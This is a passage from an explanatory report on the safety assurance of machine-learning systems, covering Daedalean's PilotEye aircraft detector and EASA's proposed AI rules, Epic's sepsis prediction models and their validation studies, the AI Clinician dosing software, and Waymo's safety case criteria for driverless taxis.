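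The bound also covers only the average error, which can hide a weak spot, as it did with SMIRK's road worker. In one of the study's pictures, a helicopter occupies a single pixel. A network could miss nearly all helicopters that small and still meet its average. Cima and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the error separately for different parts of the operational design domain.

### From missed images to failures per flight hour

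A pilot needs a timely warning rather than a correct result on every image, and that warning depends on the tracker. When the network first detects an object, the tracker opens a tentative track, which the pilot does not see. If the network keeps finding the object, the tracker confirms the track and displays it. If the network misses the object in a few images, the tracker extrapolates its path, and after a longer gap it deletes the track.

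An example with invented figures shows the effect. Suppose the camera takes one picture a second and the tracker needs detections in three out of five pictures. Each picture makes 54 tiles, so the network searches 194,400 tiles an hour. If it falsely detects an aircraft in one tile out of 10,000, it produces 19 false detections an hour, enough for most pilots to switch the system off. But if the errors are independent, three of them fall in the same tile within five pictures only about once in 500,000 hours. The tracker would not filter out a traffic cone that resembles a helicopter, because the network would make the same mistake in every picture.

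For missed aircraft, the calculation is the one Pai used for "No Entry" signs. Suppose that the network misses an approaching aircraft in 10% of pictures, independently each time. The tracker fails in a group of five pictures if the network misses three or more:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

If there is time for two such groups before the pilot has to act, both fail in about 7 out of 100,000 encounters. If an aircraft meets another on a collision course once in 1,000 flight hours, the system would fail to warn the pilot roughly once in 14 million hours. A usual limit for failures that regulators class as hazardous is one in 10 million hours, so this system would meet it.

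Suppose that 1% of approaching aircraft fly low over dark forest and that the network misses them in every picture. It misses the others in 9.1% of pictures, so its average miss rate is still 10%. The system now gives no warning in at least 1 encounter out of 100, or once in 100,000 flight hours, which is a hundred times the limit. Cima and colleagues distinguish isolated errors, which a tracker can smooth out, from errors in conditions where the network had too little training data or the task is harder. They want developers to look specifically for the second kind, which produces runs of misses.

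The confidence scores can mislead the tracker too. About 30% of the detections that a network scores at 70% should turn out to be wrong. Modern networks often fail this test, so developers have to check and correct the scores before a tracker uses them.

How rare a failure has to be depends on what it would cause. The study's hazard assessment rates the same faults for both uses of the detector:

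| Failure | Advice to a pilot | Control of an autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| The system stops, with a failure warning, and no other aircraft is on a collision course | Minor | Minor |
| The system stops, with a failure warning, and another aircraft is on a collision course | Minor | Hazardous |
| The system stops without a warning, and no other aircraft is on a collision course | Major | Hazardous |
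| The system stops without a warning, and another aircraft is on a collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Misleading information about traffic, without a warning | Major, or hazardous if there is a real threat | Catastrophic |

The last failure is catastrophic for an autonomous aircraft partly because a phantom aircraft above could make it dive close to the ground.

The ratings for the advisory version depend on the stated assumption that pilots will stay as alert to other traffic as they would without the system. Uber relied on much the same assumption in Tempe. Cima and colleagues discussed human factors during the project but left them out of the report, so it contains no evidence for the assumption.

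In another example with invented numbers, a pilot alone overlooks 50% of the aircraft on a collision course. With PilotEye on board, the pilot looks out less and overlooks 60%, while the system misses 5%. If these misses are independent, the pilot and the system both miss only 3%. But if the system stops without a warning, the pilot overlooks 60% and is worse off than without it. Neither a test of the detector nor a survey of how much pilots like the display would reveal this.

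Hazardous failures normally require assurance level B on larger aircraft. AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) reports that Daedalean is certifying PilotEye to level C. This can be consistent with aviation guidance, which allows lower levels for some small aeroplanes and where independent equipment protects against the same failure. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because the public version of the study omits the fault tree, the tracking analysis and the assignment of levels for confidentiality.

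### Five years without a certificate

In December 2021, Avidyne applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate, an approval to modify an existing aircraft design. According to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*, EASA agreed to validate the work at the same time. The expected approval date has slipped repeatedly. Warwick, in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use*, reported that Daedalean hoped for approval by the end of 2024 or early 2025. By June 2025, the date had moved to the end of that year.

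The process includes four audits, and PilotEye had passed two by 2025. AOPA reported in October 2025 that the third was due to begin in the summer. In conventional software certification, the first two audits cover the plans and the development work, and the third covers verification. Passing two therefore suggests that the regulators accepted how Daedalean meant to build its evidence, but doesn't show that they had accepted the test results.

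Gouverneur told the journalist Scerri in an interview at the 2025 Paris Airshow that how to certify such tools had been "the big unsolved debate in aviation" and that Daedalean now had a method, developed with both regulators. This is a real achievement in a field that had no method, but it has not yet led to a public approval. PilotEye still appears to be uncertified in December 2026, five years after the application.

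Daedalean also has a new owner, the Dutch drone and missile maker Destinus (2026), which completed the purchase in January for 180 million Swiss francs. In its announcement, Destinus promises to continue work on civil aviation but focuses on interceptors, cruise missiles and swarms, and puts Gouverneur in charge of military programmes. It calls Daedalean's technology "certified" without naming a certificate and does not mention PilotEye. The delay may have come from the difficulty of the evidence, from regulators who had never handled such an application, or from the company's new priorities, but no public source establishes which.

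### Two scales for the evidence

CoDANN II listed proportionality among the questions it had not addressed. EASA took it up in NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment issued on 10 November 2025. This non-binding consultation draft sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, intended to apply the European Union's AI Act to aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would connect these specifications to the existing rules for each area of aviation. The second proposal was not among the recent publications that EASA listed in a paper for a regulators' conference in September 2026.

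That paper, from EASA (2026), says the assurance effort should match both the safety risk and how far people rely on the AI. It applies the same reasoning to the tools organisations use. If Daedalean used software to label its training images and people independently checked every label, the labelling software might need no qualification. If nobody checked the labels, the software would need evidence in proportion to the harm wrong labels could do.

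For systems in operation, EASA adjusts the evidence according to the familiar measure of how severe a failure would be and how much authority the system has in relation to people. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on the proposal, Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez explains the sublevels. The examples here are illustrations, not EASA's classifications.

| AI level | Relationship | Possible example |
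|---|---|---|
| 1A | Assistance to a person | A display shows a glider ahead |
| 1B | Assistance with a decision | The display recommends turning right |
| 2A | Cooperation between person and AI | The system makes the turn while the pilot supervises |
| 2B | Collaboration between person and AI | Pilot and system work out a new route together |
| 3A | The AI decides, but a person can override it | A drone avoids traffic while someone on the ground can intervene |
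| 3B | The AI decides, and nobody can override it | A drone avoids traffic entirely alone |

A separate Level 0 covers software that processes information without any link to decisions. NPA 2025-07 deals with Levels 1 and 2.

The two scales can vary independently. A system that dims the cabin lights by itself has a lot of authority but can do little harm. A display that guides a pilot to the runway in poor visibility has no authority over the controls, yet a wrong reading could kill everyone on board.

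PilotEye is a Level 1 system, probably 1A, with assurance level C. Suppose that an engineer connects the same camera and network to an autopilot that avoids traffic by itself. With a pilot supervising, this is Level 2. With nobody supervising in real time, it is Level 3 and outside the present proposal. The hazard assessment for the autonomous version includes catastrophic failures, which normally call for assurance level A. The engineer would have to add a good deal of evidence:

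- **Accuracy.** A usual limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion flight hours, a hundred times stricter than for hazardous ones. With one threatening encounter in 1,000 hours, the system may miss at most one aircraft in a million instead of one in 10,000. By the 3/p rule, a test without failures grows from 30,000 independent encounters to 3 million.
- **Availability.** A failure with a warning is minor when a pilot can simply look out of the window. For an autonomous aircraft with another one approaching, it is hazardous. The designers would need backup cameras or computers, and evidence that these do not fail together.
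- **Conventional code.** At level C, testers run every statement in the tracker. At level A they also have to show that each condition in a decision can change its outcome by itself.
- **The response to a failure.** The flight computer needs a tested way of restoring a safe margin when the camera loses its view, for example in poor light.
- **The human role.** At Level 2, the engineer has to show who holds authority at each moment and that a pilot can notice a wrong manoeuvre and correct it. At Level 3, the evidence concerns a person far away, or an aircraft that must manage without one.

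The first item alone puts a convincing test out of reach for most companies. EASA told Halldale that it would initially limit how critical a function AI may perform. A level C display is much more likely to fall within such a limit than a level A autopilot. The arithmetic gives a reason for the limit that also applies to conventional software, because a conventional camera program would need the same 3 million test encounters if nobody could analyse its code.

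According to Mitchell, EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035, or any 3B system before 2050.

### No learning in flight, and a pilot who understands the display

NPA 2025-07 also excludes systems that keep learning in service. Developers may retrain a network on the ground and install the new version through a controlled change, while operators watch for declining performance. Because the network doesn't change between updates, its test results still apply to the version in use, but improvements arrive more slowly.

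PilotEye already works this way. Gouverneur told AOPA that its networks are fixed and always give the same output for the same input. This helps engineers investigate a fault, because they can reproduce it. It is less reassuring about the next flight than it seems, because a camera in the air hardly ever takes exactly the same picture twice. Fixing the networks also doesn't settle how much testing a retrained version needs, which CoDANN II listed as another unanswered question.

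Human factors get much more attention in EASA's recent guidance than in the Daedalean study. The agency told the September conference that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. It wants that person to have a clear and workable role, with training, alerts, a means to override the system and a way to recover from its errors. A long chapter of EASA's 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, covers subjects such as teamwork between people and AI, interface design and the handling of errors and failures. The paper is guidance to prepare applicants for later rules.

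For PilotEye, some of this depends on the display. Cima and colleagues require symbols that differ from those for transponder traffic, so that pilots know which system found an aircraft. They also propose showing a magnified picture of each detected object, so that a pilot can trust the detection at once if the picture shows a helicopter, or ignore it if it shows a traffic cone.

There is no equivalent for an aircraft that the network has missed. An empty display looks the same whether the sky is clear or the camera has missed a glider against the haze, and a missed aircraft is the more dangerous error. Pilots would need training to read an empty display as "nothing detected", and a study of where they look when the display is empty would show whether the training had worked. The same study could test the hazard assessment's assumption about alertness.

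The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and objected to rules that could give AI even limited authority in safety-critical settings. It also considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can follow how they process their inputs. Keeping people as the only decision-makers would rule out everything from Level 2 upwards, but not PilotEye. The objection to black boxes, read strictly, would rule out PilotEye too, because Gouverneur says it has millions of parameters, too many for a person to trace.

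Cima and colleagues answer that statistics about when a network fails can explain its reliability even if nobody can follow its calculations. That is a reasonable standard for a sensor, and pilots already trust instruments they could not explain in detail. But the statistics only help if they cover the conditions of the flight, and pilots cannot check this in the cockpit. The association's demand for openness is therefore most justified for the test data, whose most important parts are currently confidential.

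EASA is meanwhile extending its guidance to systems that the current proposal excludes. Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper (EASA, 2026), published in June, adds Level 3 systems, in which the human user may be far away or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. Comments closed on 12 August.

None of these documents gives engineers a complete set of accepted methods. EASA expects much of that detail to come from ED-324/ARP6983, an industry standard that the European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE are writing together. The 2024 concept paper lists it as still in progress. Without an accepted standard, each applicant has to negotiate its own methods with the regulator, as Daedalean did.

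### Tests, or a design that tolerates errors

British defence policy puts more weight on the design around the learned component. The Ministry of Defence's general policy, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), covers AI of every kind across the armed forces, so it does not set test limits for particular aircraft parts. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, takes the view in its notice RN 2025/04 that prescriptive answers are not yet possible without architectural mitigation. This means that no fixed list of tests can yet justify relying on a learned component alone, and that the rest of the system has to limit the damage the component's errors can do.

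The hybrid version of ACAS Xu is one such design, because it uses the network only where proofs show that it agrees with the original table. A more common design adds a runtime monitor that hands control to a simpler backup when the learned component misbehaves. An American standard for uncrewed aircraft, ASTM F3269-17, describes this arrangement. If there is strong evidence for the monitor, the switch and the backup, the learned component may need less evidence.

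Cima and colleagues doubt that this works in general. A car or a taxiing aircraft can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight has no equally simple safe state. The monitor may also need to be as capable as the component it checks. To identify that a traffic detector has missed a glider, a monitor would have to find the glider itself. Even a perfect monitor would only reveal the detector's failures, without making them less frequent. They conclude that the network, its tracker and the check for unfamiliar images should together carry a high assurance level, and that adding such a backup should not lower it.

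Their objections are convincing for monitors that use the same pictures, but apply less to a second source of information. In the advisory version of PilotEye, the pilot's eyes provide one, and so does transponder-based equipment when the other aircraft carries a transponder. An autonomous aircraft has no pilot to look out, and its transponder-based equipment cannot detect a glider without a transponder. AOPA reports that Daedalean is working on infrared cameras and other sensors that do not depend on visibility. If one of these missed no more than 1 aircraft in 100, independently of the ordinary camera, the camera could miss 1 in 10,000 and the pair would still meet the limit of one in a million. The test for the camera would shrink from 3 million encounters back to 30,000. The engineers would then have to show that haze, glare and small, cold gliders do not cause both sensors to miss the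 same aircraft.

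## Sepsis software in hospitals: changing patients and the clinician's part

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. One in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors can't quickly check for sepsis the way a pilot warned about another aircraft can look out of the window. They often can't be sure of the diagnosis until later.

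The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the American health-records company Epic Systems, warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used it before outsiders had properly tested it. The AI Clinician, a research system whose developers include doctors and engineers at Imperial College London, recommends drug doses for patients who already have sepsis. Its developers have published part of a safety case for it.

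### An alert that missed two patients in three

Epic's original model combines facts from a patient's electronic record, including any antibiotics, into a score from 0 to 100. It updates the score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, went back through the records of 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospital. These patients had 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and developed sepsis in 2,552 of them (7%). With an alert threshold of 6, the results were:

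| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (AUROC) | The chance that a random patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a random patient who does not; guessing gives 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Sensitivity | The share of sepsis cases in which the model alerted in time | 33% |
| Alert burden | The share of all stays with at least one alert | 18% |
| Positive predictive value | The share of stays with an alert in which the patient developed sepsis | 12% |

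Staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would have to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. If they responded to every alert, they would have to examine 109 to find one who would develop sepsis in the next four hours, according to the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation.

An alert is most useful when doctors would otherwise treat the patient late. The model flagged 183 patients who did not get timely antibiotics. It missed 1,709 patients with sepsis. Doctors treated 60% of them in time anyway, leaving about 680 whom the model missed and doctors did not treat in time. The model therefore caught only about one in five of the patients who most needed an alert.

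Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan attributes the gap between Epic's figures and its own to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened. Epic also objected that the hospital's low threshold would produce more false alarms. That is true, but with a higher threshold the software would have missed even more patients, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

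### Predicting what doctors already suspect

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 12:00 and orders antibiotics. The model processes the order and issues an alert at 12:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 3:00. An ordinary evaluation would count the alert as predicting sepsis almost three hours ahead, even though the doctor learned nothing from it.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used 77,582 stays at the same hospital between 2018 and 2020 to measure how much this matters. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

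| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model is no better than guessing. Part of the drop comes from having less data early in a stay. A simple comparison model that used no clinicians' orders also got worse, from 0.60 to 0.51, but less than Epic's did.

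The strictest figure may be slightly unfair, because doctors also order lactate tests for patients they do not think have sepsis. When Kamran and colleagues counted only orders for antibiotics or fluids as a sign of suspicion, the AUROC was 0.55, still too low to be of much use. A test can verify that scores rise before patients meet the sepsis criteria, but validation requires evidence that the alert gives staff information they do not already have, which is why a hospital buys it.

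### When the patients changed

The arrival of COVID-19 in 2020 was a severe case of distribution shift. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted daily alerts, at most one per patient, before and after the first COVID-19 case in each of four health systems. Three weeks before that case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day, so the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

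Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so they had fewer of the healthier patients. Even if none of those missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share of patients with alerts only to 14% (953 of 6,634). The rest of the increase must have come from sicker patients or a different mix of illnesses.

The study did not measure accuracy, so it does not show that the alerts became less reliable. Even accurate alerts can overload a ward. Hospitals had also designed their response around bacterial sepsis, and that response may not suit patients with COVID-19. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

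A hospital can count alerts every day without waiting to learn who had sepsis. A sudden rise can therefore prompt an investigation long before anyone can recalculate the AUROC, as long as someone is assigned to watch the count and has the authority to switch the alerts off.

### What version 2 improves

Epic released a second version of its sepsis software in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on records of their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 still used the original.

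In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it. For a fair comparison, they set each system's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Alerts per case in the next 12 hours |
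|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

The original model scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at these sites, so version 2 is a clear improvement. But a hospital can't simply copy another's threshold, because Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases with Emory's threshold of 37.

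MetroHealth has the best AUROC, yet a smaller share of its flagged patients developed sepsis than in Oregon because sepsis is rarer there. Among 10,000 patients at MetroHealth, about 180 develop sepsis, and the model flags 108 of them. It also flags 4% of the other 9,820, or 393, so about one flagged patient in five has sepsis. In Oregon, about 640 in 10,000 develop sepsis. The model flags 384 of them and 12% of the rest, or 1,123, so about one flagged patient in four has sepsis. A change in the patient population can therefore change the chance that a flagged patient has sepsis, even if the model distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without it as well as before.

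Version 2 also depends less on clinicians' suspicions than the original did, though it still depends on them to some extent. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by only about 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 visits in Massachusetts without showing staff the scores. They found no significant drop before treatment, but their results include a fall from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order.

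Measured accuracy also depends on how sepsis is defined. For the same patients and scores, the AUROC in Dutta and colleagues' study was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 under three common definitions, which counted between 2,366 and 5,832 cases. Even Sepsis-3, the definition used to train version 2, may date sepsis too late to help. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, 153 clinicians reviewed eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met that definition. At Emory, the typical correct alert came 1.9 hours before the patient met it. Eight written cases cannot represent every ward, but they suggest that an alert can come before a patient meets the definition and still come after clinicians would want to start antibiotics.

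In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 without local tuning on 31,951 stays. The AUROC was 0.86 when they counted one score per stay: the highest in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest in the whole stay for everyone else. Choosing the score this way requires knowing whether the patient developed sepsis.

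When the researchers instead checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC averaged 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. Silencing alerts for eight hours after each one reduced the AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later correct ones. The tuned models in Wong and colleagues' 2026 study scored 0.75 to 0.86 on a similar test over four hours, so local tuning may explain part of the difference.

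Once staff can see the alerts, the alerts can also affect the test results. Sepsis-3 relies partly on whether clinicians order cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts these orders for a patient without sepsis, the patient may count as a case and the alert as correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch to version 2, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. Silent testing, as in Massachusetts, avoids the problem but cannot show whether staff respond usefully to the alerts. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that Epic's alerts reduced deaths, and that before-and-after comparison had a high risk of bias.

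### Defining a dangerous dose

The AI Clinician recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Its developers trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston, as Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) describe in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. For each four-hour period, the software assigns the patient to one of 750 groups with similar data and picks one of 25 dose combinations. The training used reinforcement learning, with a reward if the patient survived for 90 days and a penalty if the patient died. The software could learn only from doses that doctors had given.

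Doctors do not agree on the best doses for sepsis, so nobody can write a simple requirement that the recommendation be correct. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) instead used clinical experts and earlier research to define four clearly hazardous decisions. They followed AMLAS, the method behind SMIRK's safety case, and counted how often the doctors in the records had made these decisions.

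| Hazardous decision | Times the situation arose | Times doctors made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| A: almost no fluids and no vasopressor for very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| B: the maximum vasopressor dose for high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| C: no fluids for very low blood pressure and signs of low blood volume | 661 | 54% |
| D: the maximum fluid dose for a patient with normal blood pressure who already has too much fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

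The original AI Clinician recommended A, B and D less often than the doctors did. The difference for C was not statistically significant. The team then retrained the software with a 30-point penalty, chosen by trial and error, for every hazardous decision.

Across 984,269 decision points, the doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions, or 2.2%. The original software recommended 20,079 and the retrained version 18,929, or 1.9%. The retrained version's total was 12% lower than the doctors', a modest reduction.

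The comparison may make the software look better than it is, because some of the doctors' decisions probably had good reasons that the records do not contain. For example, a patient with bleeding around the brain may need unusually high blood pressure, or doctors may have stopped active treatment because a patient was dying. The comparison then counts it as an improvement when the software avoids a decision that was right.

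All these counts also come from the training data, so they do not show how the software would behave with new patients. Festor and colleagues did not assess what happened to patients after safe or unsafe decisions. They estimated that retraining barely reduced the overall value of the recommendations, but the estimate depends on the reward function they had just changed. They also left AMLAS's data and deployment stages out of this study.

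A penalty discourages hazardous recommendations but does not rule them out. Since all four hazards are explicit conditions on recorded measurements and doses, a runtime monitor could block all 18,929 remaining hazardous recommendations. Its designers would still have to decide what to show the doctor instead, and the monitor would not catch hazards that nobody had defined.

### Thirty-eight doctors in a simulated ward

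The AI Clinician only recommends doses, so a doctor can reject a dangerous one. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested how often doctors do so. Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors each assessed six simulated patients, with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors prescribed doses, saw a recommendation and could then change the doses. They also said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

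The researchers invented the recommendations, so the experiment tested the doctors, not the AI Clinician. Each doctor received six recommendations, of which four were safe and two involved extreme doses.

Doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The study's summary reports 92% for unsafe recommendations, but this includes cases in which the doctor asked for a senior opinion without stopping the dose. A senior colleague would probably have caught the error, but the experiment did not test this. In about six of the 76 cases, the doctor neither stopped the dose nor asked for a senior opinion.

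Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%. The nurse tried up to three times to change each doctor's mind about one unsafe recommendation. Two junior doctors gave in and accepted a dose they had wanted to stop.

Eye-tracking worked for half the doctors. They looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe, but did not look more at its explanations or return to the patient's monitor and chart. This is evidence against relying on explanations to expose a bad recommendation, because the doctors noticed that something was wrong but do not seem to have used the explanations to check.

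### Why "a clinician decides" is a claim

Makers of medical software often point out that a clinician makes the final decision. In a safety case, this is a claim that the clinician will notice a wrong recommendation, have the time and information to recognise the error, and act to correct it. Uber made a similar assumption about its test driver in Tempe.

The experiment supports the claim, but its conditions favoured the doctors. They had no time pressure, and they committed to a dose before they saw the recommendation, which gave them something to compare it with. A third of the recommendations were also unsafe. Errors will probably be much rarer in real use, and rare errors encourage complacency.

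As a rough example, if 20 patients on a ward each got a recommendation every four hours, or 120 a day in total, and 1.9% were unsafe, as with the retrained AI Clinician, there would be about 2.3 unsafe recommendations a day. If doctors stopped 83% of them, one would still reach a patient every two or three days. If the doctors also stopped safe recommendations at the rate seen in the experiment, they would stop about 34 of those a day, and they might not stay that sceptical for long.

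Epic's alert needs different evidence because its most dangerous error is failing to alert. When the original model missed a patient, staff had no wrong recommendation to reject and had to suspect sepsis on their own. A hospital would need to know whether staff examine patients less carefully when no alert appears. None of the studies of Epic's model described here measured this.

### Rules for software that changes

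Retraining raises the question of how much approval a new version needs. In the United States, medical device makers can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), under a law passed in December 2022. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each. Other significant changes still go through the usual review.

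A plan for a hypothetical sepsis alert might let the maker retrain it every year on each hospital's records. The plan could require each new version to catch at least 60% of cases in a silent test on recent patients, with no more than ten alerts per case. It could also set a minimum AUROC for predictions made before the first lactate order, so that a new version could not pass just by tracking doctors' suspicions more closely.

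Such a plan would not have dealt with the rise in alerts in 2020, which came from a change in the patients rather than the software. It also covers only software that the FDA authorises as a medical device. In a 2021 paper quoted by Healthcare Innovation, Wong and colleagues blamed easy installation and "loose federal regulations" for the spread of sepsis models across hundreds of hospitals.

England's National Health Service (NHS) divides the work between two mandatory standards. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a health IT system, and DCB0160 to the organisation that puts it into use. Each requires a hazard log, a clinical safety case report and a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. Both organisations must update their safety cases when the system changes. The current versions of the standards date from 2018 and contain no specific requirements for machine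 learning. NHS England has since begun reviewing both.

This division suits sepsis software because many of the risks are local. Epic could supply evidence about how it built the model, but only the hospital can determine which threshold suits its patients, how many alerts its nurses can handle and who may switch alerts off. Under DCB0160, the hospital would have reason to reopen the hazard log if the share of patients with alerts suddenly doubled, even if the manufacturer had changed nothing.

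The standards largely let each organisation decide how much evidence is enough. A hospital that lists "the doctor makes the final decision" as a safeguard against wrong doses could test that safeguard by repeating the simulation with its own doctors at the end of a night shift, with only occasional unsafe recommendations.

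## Waymo's driverless taxis: strong averages and failures in particular situations

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in American cities. Unlike the driver, pilot or doctor in the earlier cases, a Waymo passenger is not expected to catch the system's mistakes. Remote staff can send the car information and advice, but its software does all the driving. Waymo has published more about its safety case than most companies, and its cars have driven far enough on public roads to be compared with human drivers.

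### Absence of unreasonable risk

The top claim in Waymo's safety case is the "absence of unreasonable risk". *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) takes its definitions from industry standards such as ISO 26262. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and it is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in the circumstances by society's moral standards. American law also defines vehicle safety in terms of unreasonable risk.

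Nobody can test a car directly against society's moral standards, so Waymo sets acceptance criteria, which define what is acceptable, and validation targets, which are the values a new version must meet. In an invented example, the criterion might be that the taxis injure no more cyclists per mile than human drivers do, and the target might be at most 0.2 crashes that injure a cyclist per million simulated miles.

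Waymo sorts hazards into three layers:

- **Architectural** hazards come from the vehicle, its sensors and its computers, such as a lidar that fails in heavy rain.
- **Behavioural** hazards come from how the car drives, such as turning across a cyclist's path.
- **In-service operational** hazards come from running the taxi service, which includes passengers, maintenance and remote assistance.

The third layer extends the safety case to the whole service. Uber's analysis was narrower, and the company relied on the test operator to make up for the software's weaknesses. But Waymo has published only its method, not the completed case, so outsiders can judge the plan but can't see most of the evidence.

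### Twelve criteria for a new version

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before it releases a new version. Here they are grouped by the discipline that supplies most of the evidence:

| Discipline | Criterion | What Waymo reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Systems engineering | System safety | Hazards, their causes and the measures against them |
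| | Cybersecurity | How an attacker could get in and what harm could follow |
| | Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible harm from each bug |
| | Risk management | Gaps in the requirements, and whether staff resolve serious ones on time |
| Verification | Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its test |
| | Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law in test scenarios and in use |
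| Validation | Collision avoidance | Responses when other road users create a conflict |
| | Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity |
| | Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| | Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
| | High severity | Situations that could cause serious injuries, including newly discovered ones |
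| | Field safety | New risks that appear during service |

To test collision avoidance, Waymo simulates conflicts, such as another car cutting in, and compares its software with a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and watching the road. It grades groups of scenarios, so a version of the software can do worse than the model in one scenario and still pass. To predict collision risk, Waymo combines real crashes with simulations of how near misses might have ended.

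None of the criteria is specifically for human-factors analysis. Four of them cover the operational layer, which includes remote assistance, and Waymo also reviews whether its operations are ready to support each release. The public description does not include a measure of how often remote staff make mistakes.

The specialists responsible for each method report to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to Waymo's Safety Board. The board can approve a version for only some conditions, introduce it gradually, or cap the miles it drives in each city. A cap limits how many people a hidden fault can hurt, but it doesn't make any single trip safer.

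The board has no formula for combining the results because, Favarò and colleagues argue, nobody can yet reduce such different risks to one number. Waymo's leaders instead judge them together, with no criterion ranking above the others. This is realistic, but it could let a good crash rate compensate for weak results on something rarer. Waymo does report that single events have blocked or restricted releases.

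A separate team writes the safety case, to reduce the risk that the people who designed the methods will just confirm their own work. The reviewers described in the paper are also inside Waymo. The criteria are published without their numerical targets, so outsiders cannot tell whether a version passed comfortably or barely.

### The record after 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up from 170.7 million six months earlier. Waymo compares their crashes on surface streets with those of human drivers in the same areas, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. It counts its own crashes, regardless of who was at fault, from reports it must file with NHTSA. The human figures come from police reports and official estimates of miles driven.

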